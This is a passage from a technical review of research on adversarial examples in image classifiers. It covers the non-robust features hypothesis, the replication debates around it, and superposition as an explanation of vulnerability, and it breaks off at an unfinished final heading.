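Random static varies equally in every direction, so it has the highest possible participation ratio. If the search stops after a very short step, the samples will still be static, and their dimension will reflect the starting points rather than the region they reached.

For $N$ images of pure static with $D$ values each, the participation ratio is about $D/(1 + D/N)$. With a million images, this formula gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10, where $D$ is 3,072, and about 130,800 for ImageNet, where $D$ is 150,528. The reported figures are about 3,060 and over 130,000, which is practically what the measurement would give if the networks had played no part in it.

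Other results in the paper support this. For standard networks, the distance from start to finish was close to zero, and the samples had the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. The caption of random letters worked as well as a real one. The samples clearly moved away from pure static only for CLIP on small images, where the distance was 2,650.

Salvatore and colleagues didn't control for this. They also started the search from photographs, but compared only the distances, which were slightly shorter than those from static and followed the same pattern across networks. They didn't report the dimension of those samples, which would show whether the samples stay near their starting points. If they do, a standard network's "cat" samples that began as photographs of trucks should have a participation ratio near that of truck photographs, around 10, rather than 3,060.

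The word "dimension" is also loose here. The set of all images that a continuous classifier scores above 90% for a class contains a small ball around each of its points, so it has all 3,072 dimensions whether the network is robust or fragile. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across directions, which depends on how they were collected.

The short distances are a more solid finding than the high dimension. In a standard network, almost any image of static, and photographs too, lies near a region where the network assigns over 90% confidence to the chosen class. This is direct evidence that nearly every image lies close to every class in these networks. But it generalizes the puzzle of the bus and the ostrich without explaining it, because the high dimension may be just another way of describing the same short distances.

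#### Correlation and cause

The results from the 18 networks don't show whether dimension affects distance. Both are measured from the same samples, and the farther the search has to move an image, the more of the original static it overwrites, so the two would be correlated even if dimension had no effect. The 90% confidence threshold adds to this problem. Standard networks often give a correctly classified photograph 95% confidence or more, but the robust ones give it only 60% to 70%, so for them the search has to go well beyond the confidence of a typical photograph. An attack doesn't require such high confidence, because it only has to cross the decision boundary.

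The link between dimension and robust accuracy also has a likely common cause. Robust networks get their robustness mostly from adversarial training, which directly penalises a network for having a wrong class close to a training image. Such training would increase the distance to other classes and raise robust accuracy, and the measured dimension would fall as a side effect. Salvatore and colleagues note that nobody had trained these networks to have low-dimensional regions, and count this in favour of their hypothesis. It also means that nobody has yet lowered the dimension alone to see whether robustness follows.

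## Patterns in photographs that classifiers use and people do not see

In Tanay and Griffin's account, a perturbation moves a picture in a direction in which natural photographs hardly vary, so the pattern it adds carries no information about what the picture shows. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, claim instead that many perturbations alter patterns that natural photographs contain and that differ from class to class. People miss these patterns because they are faint, but training a classifier only to get labels right does not discourage it from using them. If this is correct, the ostrich perturbation adds faint patterns to the bus picture that also occur in real ostrich photographs.

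### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues call any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number a feature. They shift and scale it so that over the whole data set its average is 0 and its average square is 1. With two classes, the label $y$ is +1 for one (say, ostrich) and −1 for the other (bus). A feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

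where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the data. In plain terms, the number tends to be high for ostriches and low for buses. An average of 1 means that the feature always matches the label, and 0 means that it is unrelated to the label.

A useful feature is also robust if, for some γ above zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

where $\Delta(x)$ contains all the perturbations that the budget allows and "inf" picks the most damaging one. In other words, an attacker may first push the number as far as possible towards the wrong class in every image, and the feature still matches the label on average.

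A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label in natural images but fails the second test for every γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong class.

A variant of Tanay and Griffin's example shows the difference. Two numbers again describe every picture, but now both vary and both are informative. The first, $u$, averages −1 for buses and +1 for ostriches, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second, $v$, averages −0.1 for buses and +0.1 for ostriches, but its standard deviation within each class is only 0.032. The attacker may move a picture a distance of 0.2.

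| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack | Correct labels from this feature alone, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0.71 | 0.57 | 84.1% |
| $v$ | 0.95 | −0.95 | 99.9% |

The faint number $v$ is the better guide to natural pictures, and the attacker can reverse it completely.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed problems of this type, in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. The most accurate classifier weights each number by its class average divided by its variance, which gives the score $u + 100v$ here. It labels 99.95% of natural pictures correctly, but the average bus is only 0.11 from its decision boundary. A classifier that uses $u$ alone labels 84.1% correctly, and the average bus is 1 from its boundary. An attacker who can move each picture by up to 0.2 lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 0.3% and the second's to 79%.

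The accurate classifier has a tilted boundary, much like the score $u + 10v$ in the earlier example. In that example, $v$ was 0 in every photograph, so the tilt was an accident of training and didn't improve accuracy. This classifier is accurate because of its tilt, and more training data wouldn't remove it.

### Training a network on wrong labels

To find out which of these cases real photographs resemble, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only the perturbations could teach a network anything correct:

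1. Train an ordinary classifier, in this case a ResNet-50.
2. For each training image, choose a target class $t$.
3. Run 100 steps of projected gradient descent to find a small perturbation that makes the classifier answer $t$.
4. Save the perturbed image with the label $t$, which looks simply wrong to a person.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images only.
6. Test it on ordinary, unperturbed test images with their correct labels.

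In one version, they gave each image a random target class. In the other, they gave every class a fixed target, the next class in the list, so pictures of birds got the label "cat" and pictures of deer got "dog". The ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 was 0.5, which is a typical change of about 2.3 grey levels per value. They also used restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect.

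| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet covers 203 ImageNet classes, of which 118 are dogs, so always answering "dog" would score 58% if its test set contains equally many photographs of each ImageNet class. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore easier to interpret.

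The new network was trained on birds labelled "bird" only when a random target happened to be the right class, and never in the version with fixed targets. In that version every bird was labelled "cat", so a network that learned from the visible animals would label each bird in the test set a cat and score close to zero. Yet the new network gave the correct label for 43.7% of the test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%. It had learned to recognize real birds mainly from faint patterns added to pictures of other things.

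This rules out the idea that such perturbations only exploit accidents in the first classifier. If they had changed a number that is 0 in every natural photograph, as in Tanay and Griffin's example, the new network would have learned to rely on that number. Because the number is 0 in every test image, the network would have done no better than chance. It did well above chance, so the perturbations must have changed something that also varies between classes in natural photographs. Ilyas and colleagues note that the result doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way.

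A control experiment repeated the procedure with perturbations computed on a robust network, one trained on perturbed images. Perturbations of this size rarely change a robust network's answer, so they should carry little information about the target label. With fixed targets, the new network classified only 5.8% of the clean images correctly and gave the shifted label for 65.5%. Without informative perturbations, it learned from the visible objects, as expected.

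#### Did the result hold up?

The journal Distill invited other researchers to comment on the work and published their experiments with replies. The overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, each wrote their own code for the relabelling experiment and reproduced the effect. None of the commentators reported a failed replication.

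The size of the effect varies between experiments. With fixed targets on CIFAR-10, Nakkiran's networks reached 33.2% or 23.7% accuracy, depending on the norm used to limit the perturbations. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, got 21.9% with fixed targets and 46.8% with random ones. All of these are above the 10% expected from guessing, so the perturbations carry information about real photographs. But the later figures for fixed targets are well below the original 43.7%.

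### Visible features that leak into the training set

Above-chance accuracy with random targets could also come from a robust feature that people can see. Suppose such a feature is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and a perturbation can shift it by only 0.1. With random targets, half of the images labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages 0 before the attack. The attack raises the average to +0.1 for images labelled "cat" and lowers it to −0.1 for those labelled "dog". A network can learn from this slight difference that higher values mean "cat", and it then classifies real cats correctly because their value is +1.

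Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this could contribute on CIFAR-10. He took the ten features of a linear classifier that he could prove to be robust, and trained a new linear classifier on the perturbed images using only those features. With random targets, it got 23.5% of the clean test images right, so some visible information had leaked in. This is a lower limit, because a deep network could pick up leaks that ten linear features miss. (Goh compares his 23.5% with 88%, which matches the original result for restricted ImageNet. The original figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so the leak could account for a larger share than his comparison suggests.)

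With fixed targets, the same test gave 6.81%, which is below chance. In the example, every image labelled "cat" now shows a dog, and the attack only moves the feature from −1 to −0.9. A network that uses this feature learns that negative values mean "cat" and misclassifies real cats. Leaked features therefore can't explain the result with fixed targets, and Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of it. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, reply that they designed the version with fixed targets to rule out leaked features.

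#### Learning from another network's mistakes

A network can also learn from wrong labels without perturbations. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it still generalised to the correctly labelled test set. The labels were another network's mistakes, and such mistakes aren't random. A fairly accurate network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that mistake learns that green suggests "frog", which is often true.

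Wallace regards the relabelling experiment as a special case of this, in which the second network learns the first network's rules from the first network's errors. Engstrom and colleagues accept this description and say it restates their own hypothesis. They are right that a network that copies the first one's rules will work on clean images only if those rules do. But Wallace's result also shows that learning from wrong labels doesn't by itself prove that the cues are invisible. The evidence that they are invisible comes from the small budget and the fixed targets.

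### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran thought that ordinary attacks might pick up useful patterns on the way without needing them. Changing a dog into a plane probably makes the picture slightly bluer, for example, because planes usually appear against the sky. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), he therefore looked for perturbations without such patterns. He trained ten more networks on the same task and minimised

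$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $f$ is the network under attack, $x'$ is the perturbed image, $t$ is the target and $y$ is the correct label. The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten networks $f_i$ on the right one. A pattern that really indicates planes would influence all eleven networks, so the search has to avoid it.

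The search succeeded on about 99% of images, but the perturbations almost never fooled newly trained networks. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with fixed targets:

| Perturbation | Budget | Correct label on clean images | Shifted label on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞, 8 grey levels | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | ℓ∞, 8 grey levels | 2.5% | 75.9% |
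| Ordinary | ℓ2, 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's | ℓ2, 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With his perturbations, the new network learned to match the visible objects to their wrong labels and learned practically nothing correct. A network can therefore be vulnerable both to perturbations that change patterns useful for classifying real photographs and to perturbations that exploit its own quirks. The search method determines which kind an attacker finds.

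Engstrom and colleagues answer that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. Fixing a network's quirks would still leave it vulnerable to perturbations of useful features. This reply defends their main claim, although readers could take "Not Bugs" in the title to mean that useful features explain every adversarial example.

Another part of the reply is weaker. Engstrom and colleagues argue that if ordinary attacks leaked only a few useful patterns, the new network would learn mostly from the visible objects, but theirs learned mostly from the faint patterns. In Nakkiran's run with ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations, however, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, 40.4% to 23.7%. Whether a network learns more from the faint patterns evidently depends on the details of the attack and the training.

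#### Vulnerability without any non-robust feature

Nakkiran also constructed a problem that should have no non-robust features. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels. Changing each pixel by 0.01 could then flip its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

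To fit the wrong labels, the network must give different answers for nearly identical images, which makes it oversensitive. This is overfitting, as in Tanay and Griffin's similar experiment with black and white images. It shows that adversarial examples don't require non-robust features in the data, but not how much overfitting contributes to the weakness of networks trained on photographs.

### What is wrong with the definition

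Nakkiran thinks the formal definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because every data set has such features. He argues that for any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that gives the same values on all the data.

The score $u + 10v$ from the earlier example is a case of this. It equals $u$ on every photograph in that example, so its usefulness is 1, but a perturbation slightly longer than 0.1 reverses it. By the definition, the score is a useful, non-robust feature, although its usefulness comes entirely from $u$ and its fragility entirely from $v$. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, calls such features contaminated and regards them as a flaw in the definition.

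He also looked for features that fit the idea better, by comparing trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10. He split the images into simple linear patterns and measured how useful and robust each one was. Fine-grained patterns were both less useful and less robust than coarse ones, and no single pattern was clearly useful but fragile. However, adding up many weak, fragile patterns produced a feature that was clearly useful but fragile. If 100 uncorrelated features each have a usefulness of 0.05, their rescaled sum has a usefulness of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. So a non-robust feature can be a large number of slight statistical tendencies that are good evidence only when combined, rather than a hidden picture of something.

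The relabelling experiment can distinguish contaminated features from patterns that are useful in themselves, which the definition does not do. An attack on a contaminated feature mostly changes the useless part. With fixed targets, the new network would learn the useful part with the wrong label and score below chance on clean images, as happened with Nakkiran's perturbations. The ordinary perturbations gave scores well above chance, so they must have changed patterns that are useful in themselves. Engstrom and colleagues agree that their experiments support a stronger claim than their definition expresses.

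### A training set without the fragile patterns

If non-robust features make networks fragile, removing them from the training images should help. Nobody can list these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter. The last layer but one of a network holds the numbers from which it calculates its logits, and they treated these numbers as the features it uses. For each training image $x$, they started from another training image, chosen at random, and changed it until the robust network gave nearly the same numbers for both:

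$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

where $g$ stands for the robust network up to that layer and $x_r$ is the new image. They gave $x_r$ the label of $x$. Everything that the robust network ignores should stay as it was in the random starting image, where it has nothing to do with the label. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without any perturbations.

| Training images (CIFAR-10) | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
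|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Filtered through a robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Filtered through an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the filtered images gave a fairly robust network, though much less robust than the one used as the filter. The same steps with an ordinary network as the filter produced no robustness (last row), so the procedure itself isn't the source. A different network design gave the same results, so the filtered images don't merely encode the first network's weights.

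This counts against explanations based on the training method or network design alone, since the same method and design can produce a fairly robust network when the images are different. It doesn't show that the images alone are responsible, as Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge. The filter also doesn't make robustness easier to achieve, because building it requires adversarial training.

#### A stricter test of the filtered images

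Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the filtering experiment and tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. They conclude that the robustness was largely an illusion. For an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, they report a robust accuracy of 18.9%, close to the 21.9% in the original experiment, so the two teams disagree less about the measurement than about how to describe it. The original experiment's higher figure of 48.2% was for a budget of 0.25.

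Their other tests are more damaging. When they changed the norm to ℓ∞, with a budget of 4/255, or about four grey levels, robust accuracy was 12.4%. Robust accuracy also depended heavily on whether they randomly flipped and cropped the training images, a common way to add variety to a training set. Without this step, robust accuracy for the ℓ2 budget fell from 19.5% to 8.2%, while clean accuracy fell by only four points.

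### Do the faint patterns help other kinds of training?

Li and colleagues also question whether non-robust features should be called useful. The networks discussed so far learned from labels, but other methods train a network on images alone. Contrastive learning teaches it to match two altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise. Researchers can then freeze the network and train one linear layer on its output to predict labels. Li and colleagues argue that a pattern that captures something real about birds should help under all of these methods.

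Li and colleagues built a training set of non-robust features by filtering images through an ordinary network. They then measured how much of its accuracy each training method kept when it used this set instead of the original images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, training with labels kept 64.5% of its accuracy, but diffusion training kept 14.1%. With robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one method of training.

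A network that learns to fill in patches or remove noise may score poorly because it ignores the faint patterns that connect each image to its label. Apart from those patterns, each image looks like the random photograph it started from. Picking up a change of two grey levels barely helps the network with its task, so it learns the visible content, which is unrelated to the label. The faint patterns could still predict labels in natural photographs, which is all Ilyas and colleagues mean by "useful".

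Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network. These features gave 60.0% accuracy under contrastive learning but only 18.7% under training with labels. The faint patterns a network picks up therefore depend on how it learns as well as on what the photographs contain.

### Are the faint patterns parts of visible ones?

Springer and colleagues consider two things that non-robust features might respond to. One is artefacts of the data set that are unrelated to the visible object. The other is small parts of the object, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which predict "dog" well but are easy to alter. They call the second case entanglement, because the fragile pattern occurs together with a robust one.

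To test for it, they combined the two experiments. They trained networks on relabelled images, from which the networks should learn only non-robust features, and tested them on images filtered through a robust network, where only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should be no better than chance.

On CIFAR-10, the network trained with random targets classified 21% to 23% of the filtered images correctly. Goh's leak of visible features gave about the same accuracy, so this result proves little. With fixed targets, where leaks can't help, accuracy was 11% to 14%, barely above chance. On the nine broad ImageNet classes it was 22% to 24%, and Springer and colleagues put chance at 11%.

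They argue that only entanglement can explain scores above chance with fixed targets. But the filter is imperfect, because changing an image until a robust network classifies it as a dog may also add fragile dog patterns that this network does not use, and nobody can check for every such pattern. The results make entanglement plausible for some non-robust features but do not show that it is common. They also do not show whether the entanglement is in the photographs or arises in the network, which could mix separate patterns by storing them in the same units.

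## How overlapping features inside the network can be exploited

Patterns that are unrelated in photographs can still get mixed up inside a network. Each layer outputs a fixed number of values, such as the 4,096 that feed AlexNet's last layer. Researchers who study the inside of networks usually assume that a feature, meaning a property of the image such as a wheel or a long neck, corresponds to a direction in the space of those values. The stronger the feature, the further the layer's output lies along its direction. A layer with $d$ values has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more than $d$ features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

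The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that a decoder can still recover each feature's strength closely enough, since overlap is useful to a network only if the network can still tell the features apart.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to squeeze a list of features $x$ through a narrow layer and restore it:

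$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature, $h$ is the narrow layer's output, and the constants $b$ can suppress small false readings. In one case, the network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, it represented only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon.

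Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, and non-neighbouring ones are 144° apart. If only feature A is present, with a strength of 1, the readings are 1 for A, 0.31 for each neighbour (the cosine of 72°) and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero leaves 0.69 for A and 0 for the rest, so the network recovers the right feature at reduced strength.

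This fails when two features with a common neighbour B are present together. The sum of their directions points exactly along B's, with a length of 0.62, so the network outputs B instead of the two features that are present. If features occur independently, any given pair occurs together in only 1% of examples, so the network gains more from storing five features than it loses through such mistakes. But an attacker can produce the rare combination on purpose.

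### How slight activations imitate an ostrich

The number of directions in a layer that are nearly at right angles to each other can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have an overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$.

If the directions $v_i$ all have a length of 1 and the features have activations $a_i$, then reading feature $j$ gives

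$$v_j^{\top} h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^{\top} v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is the interference from all the other features, each contributing its activation times its overlap with $j$.

Suppose a layer with 400 dimensions stores an ostrich feature and 4,000 others. Half of the others have an overlap of +0.05 with the ostrich feature and half have −0.05. A photograph of a bus fully activates 20 of the 4,000, and an ostrich reading below 0.7 has no effect on the next layer.

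| Image | Activations | Ostrich reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | ostrich feature at 1 | about 1, give or take 0.2 |
| Bus | 20 other features at 1 | about 0, give or take 0.2 |
| Bus with a computed change | as before, plus 0.01 on each of the 2,000 features with positive overlap | about 1, give or take 0.2 |

In the last row, each of the 2,000 features adds only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, but together they add 1. The next layer gets the same reading as it would for a real ostrich, although the ostrich feature is at zero and no other feature has changed by more than a hundredth of its full strength. Moving each of the 4,000 features up or down by 0.01 at random would typically shift the reading by about 0.03.

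This is the same sum as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels. Superposition explains why other features contribute to the sum, since without overlap the ostrich reading would depend on the ostrich feature alone. Elhage and colleagues point out that overlap can be the best solution even with unlimited data, so, unlike the tilted boundary in Tanay and Griffin's account, it need not come from overfitting.

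The weakness grows as more features share the same number of dimensions. If $M$ features, each represented by a direction of length 1, share $d$ dimensions, the squares of one feature's overlaps, including its overlap of 1 with itself, add up to at least $M/d$ on average. The best change of a given length can therefore move a typical reading at least $\sqrt{M/d}$ times as far as it could without overlap. For 4,001 features in 400 dimensions, that is about 3.2 times as far.

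The example assumes that an attacker can set each feature separately, but someone who changes pixels can produce only the combinations of activations that the earlier layers allow.

### Changing the overlap in toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea with perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, their networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and the vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. The calculation above predicts this, since these networks use a squared-error loss, which should grow with $M/d$. But the researchers were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

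Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained 30 toy networks, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The networks differed in how often features were present, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and more superposition went with greater vulnerability. With the kind of attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation was about 0.99. With an ordinary gradient attack, vulnerability also rose but dipped where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. The features in such a pair have an overlap of −1, so activating one can only lower the reading of the other, and the network sets negative readings to zero. This probably explains part of the dip.

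In the experiment, making features rarer changes both superposition and the data that the attack starts from. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this and argue that rarer features should, if anything, make a network harder to attack.

They then trained new toy networks on an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs. For the same data, these networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. They were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

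#### Which features adversarial training drops

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) repeated the toy experiment and proposed that adversarially trained networks reduce superposition by dropping non-robust features. To test this, he multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tried, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

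This would connect superposition with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, but the test is easy to pass. With Elimadi's settings, the attack has a length of about 1 and a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack can overwhelm any of the 70 weak features. Dropping those features also adds little to the network's error. They are non-robust only in the sense that they are faint. The toy network reconstructs its input and assigns no labels, so the experiment can't show whether the dropped features would have helped with classification.

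### Looking for superposition in ResNet18

Nobody knows the true list of features in a network trained on photographs, so researchers can't count them. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's output from a few directions chosen from a long list. They expected it to do this less well on a layer with more superposition, because there are more features to represent.

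They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, and allowed the autoencoder 8, 16 or 32 active directions at a time. For the same number of directions, it rebuilt the layers of the more robust networks more accurately. (The layer widths in their description, from 256 to 2,048, fit the larger ResNet-50. ResNet18's widest layer has 512 channels.)

Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of anything except reduced superposition that would lower the autoencoder's error. Another possible explanation is that a robust network ignores fine detail. Its layers' activations might then vary mainly along a few directions, and those few would be enough to reconstruct them well even if the features overlapped as much as before.

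They also counted active directions on attacked images. In the last stage, projected gradient descent raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. But the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. An autoencoder may also need more directions for any input unlike its training data.

In all the ResNet18 experiments, Gorton and Lewis changed robustness and measured a stand-in for superposition. They had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether robustness changed too.

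#### A measurement that disagrees

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders but got mixed results. They calculated each direction's share $p_i$ of the total activation and turned the shares into an effective number of features:

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Ten directions with equal shares of the activation count as 10, but if one has nearly all of it, the ten count as little more than 1.

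If superposition causes the vulnerability, adversarial training should lower this number. It did so in small networks and on harder tasks, by up to 60% with ten classes. But on two-class tasks, the number as much as doubled. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones. When Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its width, the rise in the late layers disappeared.

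Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity gains robustness by adding features, and one without it by dropping them. ImageNet's 1,000 classes may leave a network little spare capacity, which might explain why Gorton and Lewis saw only a reduction. Bereska and colleagues caution that their number is a proxy for complexity, not a count of features. More features also needn't mean more harmful overlap if the network arranges them better. Still, their results rule out the prediction that adversarial training always reduces the number of features.

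### Calculating the perturbation from the overlaps

The toy networks described so far reconstruct their input, so an attack on them causes a bad reconstruction rather than a wrong label. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a classification task with a known rule. Each input contains several numbers per class that measure the evidence for that class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The researchers can therefore recalculate the correct label after an attack and count only perturbations that don't alter it.

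Their network is linear. It compresses the input $x$ to $h = W_e x$ and reads the logit of class $c$ as $w_c^{\top}h$. A perturbation $r$ moves $h$ by $W_e r$, so the target's lead over the original class grows by

$$(w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{original}})^{\top}\, W_e\, r$$

For a fixed ℓ2 length, this is largest when $r$ is parallel to

$$W_e^{\top}(w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{original}})$$

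After training, the network represents the evidence for a class along nearly the same direction $w_c$ that it uses to read out the class. The best perturbation therefore changes the evidence for each class in proportion to the overlap between $w_c$ and the difference between the target and original classes' directions.

Suppose a network represents three classes in two dimensions, with bus at (1, 0), ostrich at (0, 1) and goldfish at (1, −1)/√2. The best perturbation for turning bus into ostrich follows the difference between them, (−1, 1). In relative terms, it changes the evidence for bus by −1, for ostrich by +1 and for goldfish by −1.41. The evidence for goldfish changes most, even though the picture has nothing to do with goldfish. If goldfish were at (1, 1)/√2 instead, its evidence would not change.

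Stevinson and colleagues compared the calculated perturbations with those that projected gradient descent found. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, versus about 0 for random directions. The two would agree closely even in a network without overlap, because in a linear network the calculated direction is the gradient of the target's lead, and projected gradient descent follows gradients.

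The stronger evidence comes from varying the number of classes that share the dimensions. These are the shares of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack:

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The pattern depends on the number of dimensions as well as the number of classes. Eight classes in two dimensions left an accuracy of 11.1%, while ten classes in five dimensions left 87.2%. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, so its features no longer overlapped. This removed the vulnerability in this task. In 1,000 attempts, no adversarial example was found, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one.

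#### Why a perturbation might fool a second network

If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of another's, their features overlap in the same way, and the same perturbation works best on both. Whether two networks share an arrangement depends on the training data. Networks tend to place features that often occur together where they interfere least. Strong correlations in the data therefore leave few possible arrangements, while independent features can go almost anywhere.

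Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data and tried each network's perturbations on another trained on the same kind:

| Correlations in the data | Perturbations that fooled the other network |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Between pairs of classes | 33% |
| Among all classes, in a ring | 98% |

The arrangements also became more similar in the same order. This gives a concrete reason for transfer in the toy task, though the networks had only a few classes and one narrow layer.

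### Vision transformers with and without a bottleneck

The same researchers then trained vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information across them. They inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, before the logits. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the bottleneck had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions.

For each successful attack, they calculated how strongly the pixel changes pushed each class's logit up or down. They compared this with the effect predicted from the overlaps between the class directions $w_c$, leaving out the original class and the class that the attack produced. For instance, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also raised the logit for ship and lowered the one for horse. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most two grey levels.

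| Dimensions in the bottleneck | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with the prediction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation also fell with wider bottlenecks on three other image sets, for example from 0.61 to 0.34 on CIFAR-100.

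A similar effect appeared without an imposed bottleneck. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the network's 384-dimensional output vary along fewer directions. As the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The correlation shows that an attack's side effects on other classes follow the overlaps, but not that the overlaps make the attack possible. The network computes all the logits from the same few numbers, so any attack that moves those numbers from "truck" towards "car" must also shift the logits of classes whose directions overlap with that movement.

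Accuracy under attack is more informative, and it hardly changed. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images, by contrast, rose from 50.2% to 77.2% with a wider bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues take this difference as evidence that the vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity. But reducing the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12 raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points, which is evidence against overlap in this layer as the main cause. Of the images the network classified correctly when clean, it still classified about 20% correctly under attack with the narrowest bottleneck and about 15% with the widest. Overlap in the earlier layers, which the experiment didn't manipulate, could still be responsible.

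### Main cause or one cause among several?

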